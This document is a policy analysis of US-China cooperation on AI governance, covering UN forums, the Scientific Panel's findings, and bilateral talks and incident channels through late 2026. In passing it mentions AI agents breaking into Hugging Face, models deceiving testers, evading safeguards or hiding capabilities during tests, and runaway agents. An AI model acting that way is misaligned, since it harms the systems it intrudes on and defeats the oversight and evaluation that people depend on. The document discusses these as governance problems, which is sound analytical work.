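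| Proposal | China would have to | The United States would have to |
|---|---|---|
| Sun | Discuss AI in nuclear command in more detail, and help to persuade Russia | Discuss the same details, and sponsor UN statements jointly with China |
| CICIR | Share leadership with Washington, and defend the result to the Global South | Accept China as a co-author of rules for other countries |
| Cai | Report its own AI incidents, and use shared terms and test formats | Do the same, stop treating its own tests as the standard, and help developing countries |

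### A circle of two

Chinese officials condemn small circles that write rules for others, and that criticism would also apply to rules drafted by China and the United States alone. Sun denied that US-China cooperation was meant to create a "G2" and presented it as a responsibility that comes with the two countries' capabilities. He wrote that no effective framework could function without both. That is a good reason to include both countries, but it does not explain why they should write the first draft.

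Sun told a forum in Hong Kong that the major powers' active engagement was the basis for Global South countries to take part, according to Chen and Chen in *Chinese and US experts agree*. Rules made without China and the United States would not cover most of the important AI systems. Sun also wanted the two governments to develop methods for risk classification and assessment that "a broader range of countries" could accept.

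Cai wrote that AI governance must not become a "closed club" and that developing countries should not be "mere rule-takers." Yet much of what she offered them was help, including open-source tools, training and compliance templates. Countries that receive these templates from Beijing and Washington would still be following rules set by those two governments.

CICIR's position is less clear. Three weeks after the essay, Li (2026), the director of its president's office, accused Anthropic in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* of creating an "exclusive AI club" by giving access to its Mythos model only to selected users, including the American and British governments. Li called for multilateral coordination against AI's risks. This doesn't contradict the essay, because Li was writing about access to a model and the essay was about who could lead other states. But the two views would conflict if Beijing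 and Washington agreed to keep the most dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals, because they would have to restrict access, which might exclude most countries again.

Whether an agreement between two states is a closed club depends largely on whom it binds. A hotline between them, or a promise about their own nuclear weapons, sets no rules for Brazil or Kenya, but a testing standard meant for every country would. Those countries would need a chance to change the standard before it was final. Inviting them to sign afterward would not be enough by China's own standards, since the G7 also invited other governments to support its Hiroshima AI Process after writing the main texts.

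The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows that two rivals can write a first draft and let others improve it. The United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts in 1967. Countries without nuclear weapons then won an article committing the parties to negotiate on disarmament, and the treaty opened for signature in 1968. Nearly every state has since joined, though China denounced the treaty as a plot by the two superpowers and stayed out until 1992. Neither Sun nor Cai specified when other governments could amend a draft by Beijing and Washington.

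### Official statements from September to November 2026

China's official position that autumn was closest to Cai's. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the American and Chinese passages on the September agreement, neither of which mentions a third country. But two days later, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun expressed support for the UN and also praised the dialogue as an "important pathway for global AI for good and for all," according to The Express Tribune.

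Guo also tied the dialogue to a relationship based on "respect, fairness and reciprocity," and Xiong reported that Xi used the same three words in Shenzhen on November 19. The White House had put "fair and reciprocal" in the title of its fact sheet on the September visit. The shared wording doesn't mean Washington has accepted Cai's idea of reciprocity, under which neither country's tests would become the standard for both.

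Cai's bounded agenda has come mostly from the American side. The Express Tribune reported that Bessent had named uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors as possible topics. Both fit within Cai's limits, but Beijing still had not published an agenda. Trade negotiators had also taken over much of the work. CGAIG had expected this to pull the talks toward export controls, but the September discussions reportedly left out chips.

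Sun's proposal partly matches the agreement on military decisions that, according to AsiaOne, Bessent described after Shenzhen. That agreement would go well beyond nuclear weapons, and beyond the strategic systems Sun had in mind, but the Chinese account left it out. Neither government appears to have announced a joint effort to bring in Russia, Britain or France.

The official statement closest to the idea of joint leadership came from Washington. On November 10 or shortly before, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries should show how major powers can combine competition with responsible leadership, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He described a dialogue that would protect the two countries and prevent misunderstandings between them, a much narrower aim than leading the world toward a common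 framework.

Trump then made the wider step look unlikely. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he opposed global regulation of AI on the same day that Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. He objected to rules that might constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That objection might not rule out a statement on nuclear weapons or training for developing countries, but it probably would rule out a joint US-Chinese draft of binding safety tests for every country.

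## What UN forums can do about frontier AI risk

Binding UN limits on the most powerful models are out of reach while Trump opposes them, but UN forums can still assess evidence and propose norms without an American signature. The General Assembly created two bodies for this in August 2025, and their first year shows how much of their work deals with frontier AI risk.

### The Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue

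The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews the evidence, and governments, companies and researchers discuss it each year at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN General Assembly created both through resolution 79/325, which it adopted by consensus, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

| | Scientific Panel | Global Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
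| Mandate | Assess AI's opportunities, risks and effects | Exchange practices and look for common approaches to civilian AI |
| Members | 40 experts from all five UN regions, serving in a personal capacity | All UN member states; companies, researchers and civil society also take part |
| Timetable | Three years, with annual reports and shorter briefs | Two days a year: Geneva in July 2026, New York on May 3–4, 2027 |
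| Binding decisions | None | None |

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance can't negotiate treaties. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, described it as an informal space with no new money from the UN's regular budget. They hoped it would still lead to firmer outcomes, including a "Global Frontier AI Evaluation Framework" with common tests, shared risk categories and disclosure thresholds. Governments would have to negotiate such a framework elsewhere or change the Dialogue's mandate.

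They may not have long to do so, because the Assembly has authorized only one more meeting of the Dialogue. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reported this from an off-the-record discussion among policy specialists.

### What the Panel has found

The Panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety Report, and the journalist Maria Ressa. The 40 members finished a preliminary report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026), and presented it in Geneva on July 6.

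The Panel found that the amount of software work AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lag behind, according to a summary by Tanner and colleagues. It warned that safeguards in general were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026). It also said that governments need evidence to govern AI, but that it may be too late to act once the evidence is clear.

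The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicize the Panel's work. That leaves each government free to emphasize the findings it likes. In Geneva, Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, said the report confirmed what developing countries had long argued about the concentration of computing power and expertise. According to *Setting the Scene*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the plenary, the speech did not address the warning about control.

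The Panel's independence is also in question. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the meeting that the Panel's members were independent of any government, company or institution. But China Electronics News's *李乐成出席联合国首届人工智能治理全球对话* (2026) reported that the Panel's Chinese scientists used the sessions to present China's AI achievements and contributions to the world. One of them, Song Haitao, head of a Shanghai research institute, told delegates that China was systematically building developing countries' capacity through the UN, according to Xinhua's *国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (2026). Scientists can praise their country without distorting a joint report, but speeches like these give skeptics in Washington an easy reason to dismiss it. Five researchers, including Virginia Dignum, argued in Tech Policy Press that week that the preliminary report did not establish the Panel's independence.

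More fundamentally, the Panel has no power to enter a laboratory. Participants in the discussion Tanner and colleagues summarized complained that outsiders know little about how leading developers manage risks internally, beyond what the companies publish. The Panel can therefore report that control methods lag in general, but it probably couldn't discover that a particular unreleased model had deceived its testers.

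Shared findings can still help rivals reach an agreement. In 1955 the General Assembly set up a scientific committee on atomic radiation, with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. Its first report, in 1958, gave both sides a jointly written account of the danger, concluding that even small amounts of radiation could cause genetic harm. In 1963 Washington, Moscow and London negotiated a ban on most nuclear tests among themselves. The Cuban missile crisis and public anger about fallout also pushed them toward the ban, so the committee deserves only part of the credit.

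### What governments asked for in Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries came to the Dialogue's first full meeting on July 6 and 7, 2026, along with more than 60 ministers and 1,000 organizations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. The organizers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most others ranked safety first.

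China's requests fit this pattern. Li Lecheng, the minister of industry and information technology, led its delegation. According to China Electronics News, he backed the UN as the main channel and offered to help other countries, especially in the Global South, develop AI technology and services. He also called for cooperation on open-source AI, and for a governance framework and standards with broad support. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China's Permanent Representative to the United Nations Office at Geneva* (2026), Ambassador Jia Guide asks governments to focus on capacity building and calls for a secure and reliable digital future, but the account contains no proposal for controlling the most capable models.

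The blocs China belongs to had a similar focus. The Group of 77 and China called AI "first and foremost a development issue." It asked for permanent capacity building beyond isolated training courses, and voluntary funding to support it. Zambia, speaking for the Group of Friends it leads with China, wanted capacity building at the center of the Dialogue's work.

In Zambia's speech, the Group of Friends also asked countries to share risk assessment tools and safety testing data, including between North and South. This was the speech's most relevant request for frontier AI risk. On July 8, at a UN technology summit held the same week, a Chinese research academy invited organizations worldwide to pool their methods and resources for evaluating AI models. That initiative could become useful safety work if it covers cyberattacks and biological weapons as well as ordinary performance.

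Leaders of both rich and poorer countries raised concerns about losing control of AI. Eswatini's prime minister, Russell Dlamini, said AI systems must not "determine their own growth path outside clear human authority." Georgia's president, Mikheil Kavelashvili, spoke of preventing existential risks, and Luxembourg's prime minister, Luc Frieden, said governments should be ready to write binding rules where voluntary principles fall short. Guterres asked for common baselines for frontier systems and common methods to verify their risks. He then spent much longer on a pledge to protect children from harmful AI and proposed three rules for it.

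The meeting ended with a summary by its co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. They saw governments converging on four points, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, from the UN's office for digital technologies:

- AI holds promise for development, if countries weigh the risks and build capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills require investment and cooperation.
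- Human rights, and children in particular, need protection.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these is specifically about frontier AI risk, although one of the four thematic discussions, lasting almost three hours, was on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, identified access to AI and the capacity to govern it as the one recurring theme that could produce commitments. It found very little in the statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security.

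This was only a first meeting, and the agenda could change. But governments chose these priorities themselves, so more American interest alone might not move frontier AI risk up the agenda.

### Washington's objections

The United States did not force a vote when the Assembly created the Panel and the Dialogue. But a month later, on September 24, 2025, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that Washington rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI, and described existential risk as an "ideological fixation," according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*. No other country objected in this way. The US government did not attend the Dialogue's launch the next day, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

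In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the Panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Washington still sent a representative to the Geneva meeting in July. Katie Strickland, a White House science and technology adviser, spoke mostly about adoption and economic growth.

Trump restated the objection himself on November 19, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He said AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He also said the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation" and would not allow it, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Anadolu's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026) gave the key word as "globalist" instead of "robust." If Anadolu heard correctly, Trump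 was objecting to international rules in particular, and strict American ones might still be possible. Binding UN rules would be unacceptable to him under either version.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, gave three explanations for the American position in 2025: the administration thought global governance would slow innovation and the spread of American values, it wanted the world to adopt American technology and standards, and it doubted the large-scale risks that might justify global rules. The third explanation has become less convincing because, by September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was suggesting uncontrollable AI agents as a topic for talks with China.

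The US administration doesn't reject all multilateral texts on AI. In June 2026 it signed a joint statement with 34 other countries supporting a pro-growth approach. Its disagreement with the UN therefore seems to be mostly about who writes the rules and how strict they are. Better evidence from the Panel might make American officials more worried about AI, but it wouldn't necessarily make them want the UN to deal with it.

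### Without one of the two leading developers

The Panel found that the United States has roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 percent. If every country except the United States followed a UN rule on training powerful models, the rule would cover only about a quarter of that computing power. CSIS concluded that Washington's rejection greatly reduced the Dialogue's near-term relevance.

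A rule about buying models could reach further, because governments could ask American companies for safety test results before buying, just as WAICO's members could ask Chinese developers for them. A small country probably can't get much from a large company by itself, and may not know what to ask for, but a UN text could give 100 countries the same list of questions. Washington might put pressure on governments that used the list, but it could not easily stop them from asking.

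The UN can also talk to American companies directly. In July 2026 its telecommunications agency, with Rwanda's president and the head of Salesforce, launched a commission of heads of state and executives from companies including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The commission has the right people to discuss frontier AI risk, but it chose to prioritize the 2.2 billion people still offline.

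Norms written without the United States may also be useful to a later US administration. Washington endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019, during Trump's first term, and led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in 2024, under Biden. A future president who wanted to return to the UN could adopt an existing text instead of waiting years for a new one.

American opposition also makes it hard to tell how much China would accept. Beijing risks little by supporting a global framework while Washington is certain to block any binding version. CSIS interpreted China's support as a way to weaken American leadership and gain soft power, but Chinese officials may also sincerely believe in the UN route. Their requests in Geneva don't settle the matter, because none would have burdened Chinese developers much. A better test would be whether China would accept a UN rule requiring its own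 companies to disclose dangerous capabilities, even if American companies didn't have to.

Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarized doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in autumn 2026 unless the United States and China cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open-weight models. One participant saw the UN's most plausible role as coordinating existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks.

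### Autonomous weapons and business conduct

Two earlier UN efforts suggest how long it might take to agree on rules for frontier AI, and what happens when a text isn't binding.

Governments decided in 2013 to discuss weapons that can select and attack targets without human intervention. The talks take place in Geneva under a convention on conventional weapons, whose members decide by consensus. On November 21, 2026, they finally agreed to start developing rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

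China's position on autonomous weapons shows why definitions have taken so long. In 2018 it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. But it defined these as weapons that, among other conditions, nobody could stop once they had started, and few armies would want such a weapon. Governments could easily argue in the same way over which AI models are powerful enough for a UN rule to cover.

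If the Dialogue took up a frontier AI agreement in May 2027 and governments moved at the same speed, they would start drafting in 2040. Civilian AI might be easier to negotiate, since generals have less say in it. But American and Chinese negotiators would know that the most capable models also have military uses.

The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Geopolitechs suggested as a model for AI's more ordinary risks, are a more encouraging case. Like governing AI, protecting human rights in business is politically sensitive and depends on companies' cooperation. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, developed the principles as the secretary-general's special representative. Under them, states have a duty to protect human rights, companies have a responsibility to respect those rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the principles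 without a vote in 2011, when both the United States and China were members.

No company had to follow the principles, but many wrote them into their policies and supplier contracts, and governments began to turn parts of them into law. A 2017 French law, for example, requires large companies to look for human rights abuses in their supply chains and try to prevent them. The non-binding principles therefore achieved more, and sooner, than negotiations on a binding treaty about business and human rights, which began in 2014 and were still going on more than a decade later.

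A short UN text on frontier AI could spread in the same way. It might recommend that developers test models for dangerous capabilities before release, publish the results and report serious incidents. Investors, insurers and government buyers could then use it, even in countries whose governments had opposed it.

There are three reasons to expect less from such a text than from Ruggie's principles. First, it could be slow to take effect. Ruggie began in 2005, and the French law came 12 years later. Second, few people outside an AI company know how it tests an unreleased model, whereas workers and journalists can often see abuses in a factory. Third, and most seriously, partial compliance would help much less. Most garment workers benefit if most clothing companies treat them better, but if nine of ten AI developers make sure their models won't help design a pathogen, a terrorist can still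 use the tenth developer's model.

### Secrets, warnings and inspections

UN forums are suited to scientific assessments and norms, which can wait for an annual meeting and carry more weight when 163 delegations have had a chance to discuss them. Other work on frontier AI risk can't be done in an annual meeting of that size.

Confidential exchange is the clearest example of the Dialogue's limits. The Geneva plenary was public, with thousands of participants and a transcript online, so no official would describe an unfixed software flaw there or explain how a model had evaded its developer's safeguards. Some UN bodies do handle secrets, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency, which protects confidential information about nuclear sites. But the agency has permanent staff and legal agreements with the countries it inspects, and the Dialogue has neither.

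The Dialogue is also unsuited to urgent warnings. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face on July 11, 2026, four days after the Geneva meeting closed. A government that wanted to raise the break-in at the next Dialogue would have to wait until May 2027. A standing list of contacts, like the one the UN already keeps for cyber incidents, would suit such warnings better.

Checks on developers are the hardest to carry out, because a host country can refuse to admit inspectors. The Security Council can impose obligations on every UN member, but the United States and China can each veto its decisions. A UN inspection system that covered the leading developers would therefore need both governments' agreement.

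The Panel could begin some of the technical work without that agreement. Inspectors would need to know what to measure, how much access to a model they needed, and how to tell whether it was hiding a capability during a test. If scientists from many countries had already worked on those questions, Washington and Beijing would have less to argue about when they negotiated.

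## What direct talks with Washington have produced

Since May 2024, American and Chinese presidents or officials have discussed AI in Geneva, Lima, Beijing, New York, Washington and Shenzhen. The two sides have agreed on a principle about nuclear weapons, a dialogue and an incident channel. Washington also reports an understanding about military AI. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that these talks had changed how either government or its companies handled AI.

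### Geneva, May 2024

The first official talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation. According to Geopolitechs, the delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the economic planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side.

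At the first bilateral talks on AI, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. Geopolitechs took this to mean surveillance, disinformation and human rights, which it thought the Biden administration had to mention with an election coming. The Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry and used the talks partly to argue for the UN as the main channel. The Americans spoke of building "global consensus" but seemed reluctant to use words like "rules" or "standards."

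The two sides agreed that AI brings opportunities and risks and needs global governance, which neither had disputed. They issued no joint statement and started no joint project. Geopolitechs still considered the talks a success because they were calm despite tense relations, which seems a fair standard for a first meeting. But tensions continued outside the talks, and on the same day Biden announced that the tariff on Chinese semiconductors would double to 50 percent.

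### The nuclear understanding of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima on November 16, 2024, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also said that both countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly.

The nuclear principle covers only the final decision, not the earlier steps that Sun Chenghao wants the two governments to examine for AI risks. It doesn't define control or give either country a way to check on the other. It also doesn't apply to conventional weapons, which a machine is far more likely to fire.

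The new element of the Lima principle was Xi's personal endorsement. American policy already went further. The Pentagon's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a human involved in all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, so the United States could accept the principle without changing anything. China publishes so little about its nuclear command that outsiders can't tell whether it had to change anything.

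### Two years without a second round

For much of 2024, a second round of AI talks looked likely. Both delegations left Geneva wanting to continue. In August, US national security adviser Jake Sullivan met Foreign Minister Wang Yi in Beijing, and according to China's account of the meeting, the two governments would arrange another round at an appropriate time. They did not hold one before Biden left office in January 2025, and neither government seems to have explained why.

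One likely reason is that neither government got what it wanted from the first round. Other disputes also interfered. In July 2024 China suspended its nuclear arms control talks with the United States to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. It didn't announce a similar suspension for AI, but the decision showed that Beijing, too, would stop discussing one danger because of an unrelated dispute. On December 2, 16 days after the Lima meeting, Washington restricted sales of advanced memory chips and chipmaking equipment to China and put about 140 more companies on its trade blacklist.

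Trump then took office, revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day, and spent the spring in a tariff war with China. Any of these events could have delayed a second round of talks. No public evidence points to one in particular, but they make it hard to blame the delay on Washington alone.

### Beijing, May 2026

Trump and Xi agreed to resume official AI talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Bessent told CNBC during the summit that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking." According to Domino Theory, a Taiwan-based news site, he wanted a protocol of best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors.

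Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun confirmed the agreement on May 19 but described a broader purpose. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of developing AI and improving its governance for the common welfare of the international community, and mentioned no particular danger. The two governments had not yet publicly agreed on the purpose of the talks.

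Bessent also said he did not think there would be discussions if China were leading the technology race, according to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*. In July Asia Times summarized the opposite view among Chinese commentators, that Washington had asked for talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after 28 countries joined China in founding WAICO. Each explanation flatters the side that gave it. If, as Bessent suggested, the talks depend on an American lead, they will be least secure when Chinese models catch up, and by then both countries would have equally dangerous systems.

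Four months passed before officials met. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported that the two sides had not settled the dates but expected to meet before Xi's visit to Washington.

### New York and Washington, September 2026

The two sides met in New York on Sunday, September 20, as part of their eighth round of trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the American one, with US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) mentions AI in only one sentence, at the end.

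These negotiators were far more senior than the officials sent to Geneva, so they could probably get a president's approval faster. But their main business was trade, and Xinhua's account names no technical experts. Bessent did have a practical interest in AI. The Daily Signal reported that in May his department was working with the 11 largest American banks to make sure they fixed software flaws, as models such as Anthropic's Mythos became more capable.

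The alert system Bessent proposed in New York was for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Beijing was still concerned about American restrictions, despite the silence on chip controls that Stanciuc reported. He Lifeng had expressed "serious concern" about recent US measures in a call with Bessent on July 30 (TTNews, 2026). Keeping chips out of the AI session probably made an agreement easier, since the subject had divided the two delegations in Geneva.

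Xi's state visit to Washington followed from September 23 to 25. The American results appeared in The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and the Chinese ones in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The passages on AI, which ChinaTechNews quoted together, are almost the same:

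| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
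| Shared terminology | Both sides agreed to say "super intelligence" | Not among the eight listed outcomes |

The difference in names could matter if anyone had to apply the text. Researchers usually reserve "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans at almost everything, while Trump uses it for AI in general because he dislikes the word "artificial." Under the researchers' definition, the agents that broke into Hugging Face would not have caused an "SI incident," so officials would need to confirm that they mean AI in general. The Chinese text doesn't have this problem because it uses the ordinary name for AI.

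The deadlines also differ slightly, so a meeting in October would have met the White House's but not China's. Neither text defines "incident", and Berkowitz noted that it was unclear what each government would have to tell the other.

The AI agreement is seventh on the Chinese list. Below the list is an agreement between the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. That could turn out to be more useful, because if one side's drone malfunctioned near the other's ships, officers would probably need a way to reach each other before they needed a dialogue about AI. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that such working-level arrangements seemed intended to make stability more durable than personal diplomacy between the two leaders could.

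The two leaders agreed less on what should follow. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reported that Xi urged AI safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs. Within days of the summit, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios wrote in a post that Stan quoted that the new dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance." Washington, then, was willing to exchange warnings and views with Beijing, but not to let those exchanges grow into global rules.

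### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent described a more technical agenda on November 10. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (ChinaTechNews, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Eight days later, US officials were saying that the presidents' talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement (Stan, *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, 2026).

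Trump and Xi agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety when they met on November 19, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a specific definition. The agreement was some movement from September, when he had been reluctant to add any guardrails, but nobody has published a list of them.

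Bessent's account the next day was more specific but not entirely consistent. He told CNBC that the presidents had agreed humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes," and then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions," AsiaOne reported. The first rule is broader. Warships in both navies carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a sailor would react too slowly. The first rule might require both navies to change how they use those guns, but the second probably would not. Bessent later spoke of launching a "major military operation," which suggests he had the narrower rule in mind.

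According to the Chinese account, by Xiong, Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence." Xiong uses that term only when reporting what Trump said, so Beijing apparently still hadn't adopted the name the White House considered agreed upon.

That account does not mention the military understanding. Xi's general wish to keep AI under human control is compatible with the understanding, and Chinese officials may have preferred the broader phrase. But Washington would find it hard to hold Beijing to a promise that only Washington has reported. Udinmwen (2026) noted on November 28, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

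### The November exchange and the incident channel

There is no public record that the AI exchange due in November took place as a separate meeting. On October 8 a reporter asked when the new dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, without naming it, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the talks were still due as of November 17.

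As of December 5, neither government appeared to have reported holding the exchange, postponing it or setting a new date. Officials may have met without announcing it. Either government could also argue that the Shenzhen summit was the exchange, because Bessent had said beforehand that the summit would advance the dialogue, but a conversation between presidents can hardly have covered methods of testing models in much depth.

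There is also no public sign that the incident channel works. EconoTimes found that public statements did not specify who would staff it or what should happen after an alert. No reports have emerged of a test message or a real warning.

The Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow began working on August 30, 1963, 71 days after the two governments signed an agreement with an annex describing the equipment and cable route. By December 5, 2026, the AI channel's agreement was almost as old, and no such details had been published. The AI channel needs less equipment, since China and the United States could start with two phone numbers, while the hotline needed new teleprinters. But the remaining work is harder in one respect, because the two governments still have to agree on what counts as an AI incident, whereas nuclear war needed no definition in 1963.

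A hotline also doesn't help if one side refuses to answer. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defense minister, and Beijing refused. An AI agreement would be more reliable if it required both sides to reply within a fixed time, even during a political dispute.

### American measures around the talks

Chinese skeptics judge Washington by what it does outside the meetings. On September 8, 2026, two weeks before Xi's state visit, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's article *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation means training a model on a rival model's outputs. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions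 on China's access to advanced chips. AsiaOne reported that the restrictions also covered overseas data centers where Chinese customers rent computing power.

By then Washington had also signed an agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. Asked whether the agreement would affect the summit, Mao Ning said that AI was the common property of humanity and that nobody should form closed and exclusive small circles around it, China News Service reported in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). Xiao Qian had also complained in August about new sanctions. The distillation charges could give Washington grounds for more sanctions, and Udinmwen wrote in late November that Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies.

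American officials and experts give several reasons for these measures. Bessent said that "dangerous" Chinese models were being used in cyberattacks and that the best defense was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, argued in a May memo summarized by Domino Theory that if Chinese models caught up, companies in both countries would feel pressure to release products sooner and test them less. Both governments would also hesitate to regulate, it said. Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls under Biden, wanted a targeted safety dialogue alongside tighter controls. He argued that a larger lead would let the United States develop the AI regulations it thought best and then push China to adopt them.

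McGuire's plan is close to what Chinese skeptics fear because it treats the talks as a way to pass on American rules. Other American experts opposed it. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA Group wrote that portraying Chinese progress as the product of theft and loopholes would make a technical safety dialogue harder. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations would consider easing the controls in exchange for a safety pact, partly because the controls had not stopped China from building powerful AI.

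The events of 2026 partly support both camps. The presidents still met three days after the new restrictions, so sharper competition is at least compatible with talking. But the talks have had little substance, which could mean that the restrictions have already reduced the trust needed for detailed technical work. Nobody can know what the talks would have achieved if Washington had been friendlier.

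The reasons behind the distillation charges are also in dispute. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using model outputs to build competitors, though distillation is common and not in itself illegal. In Reuters' November 2026 report *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, one unnamed US official called distillation Washington's main explanation for China's narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. In talks that July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. Distillation can also let a company copy a model's skills without its safeguards, so the commercial dispute raises a safety question that the new dialogue could take up.

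Washington has both tightened and loosened export controls. In January 2026 the Trump administration approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, without being prompted by any AI safety talks. In November Bessent said that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under license and that Chinese buyers had placed few orders, so American controls do not account for all of China's chip shortage.

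Direct talks have not restrained American policy on chips, as skeptics point out. But in 2026 Washington agreed to a dialogue and itself proposed the alert system, which is evidence against the view that it won't deal with Beijing at all.

### Declarations, procedures and conduct

| Result | Type | Known effect by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | Exchange of views | No agreed project |
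| Human control over nuclear use, November 2024 | Declaration | None visible; US policy already went further |
| AI dialogue, agreed in May and named in September 2026 | Procedure | One session in New York before the announcement; no separate session reported since |
| Incident channel, September 2026 | Procedure | No published contacts and no reported use |
| Human involvement in military decisions, November 2026 | Declaration, reported by Washington | No explanation of how it would work |

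None of these results has yet changed conduct in a way outsiders can see. A visible change might be an American laboratory running a test Chinese scientists suggested, or a Chinese ministry warning Washington about a runaway agent. Other changes would be invisible, such as a general in either country canceling an automated weapon after Lima or Shenzhen, so the lack of evidence doesn't prove nothing happened.

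If anything has changed, it is how the two governments negotiate. In 2024 they spent part of their only meeting arguing about chips, but in September 2026 they kept chips out of the session and agreed on an incident channel within a week. One successful week is limited evidence of change. Still, if someone staffs the incident channel, it is the result most likely to matter in an emergency.

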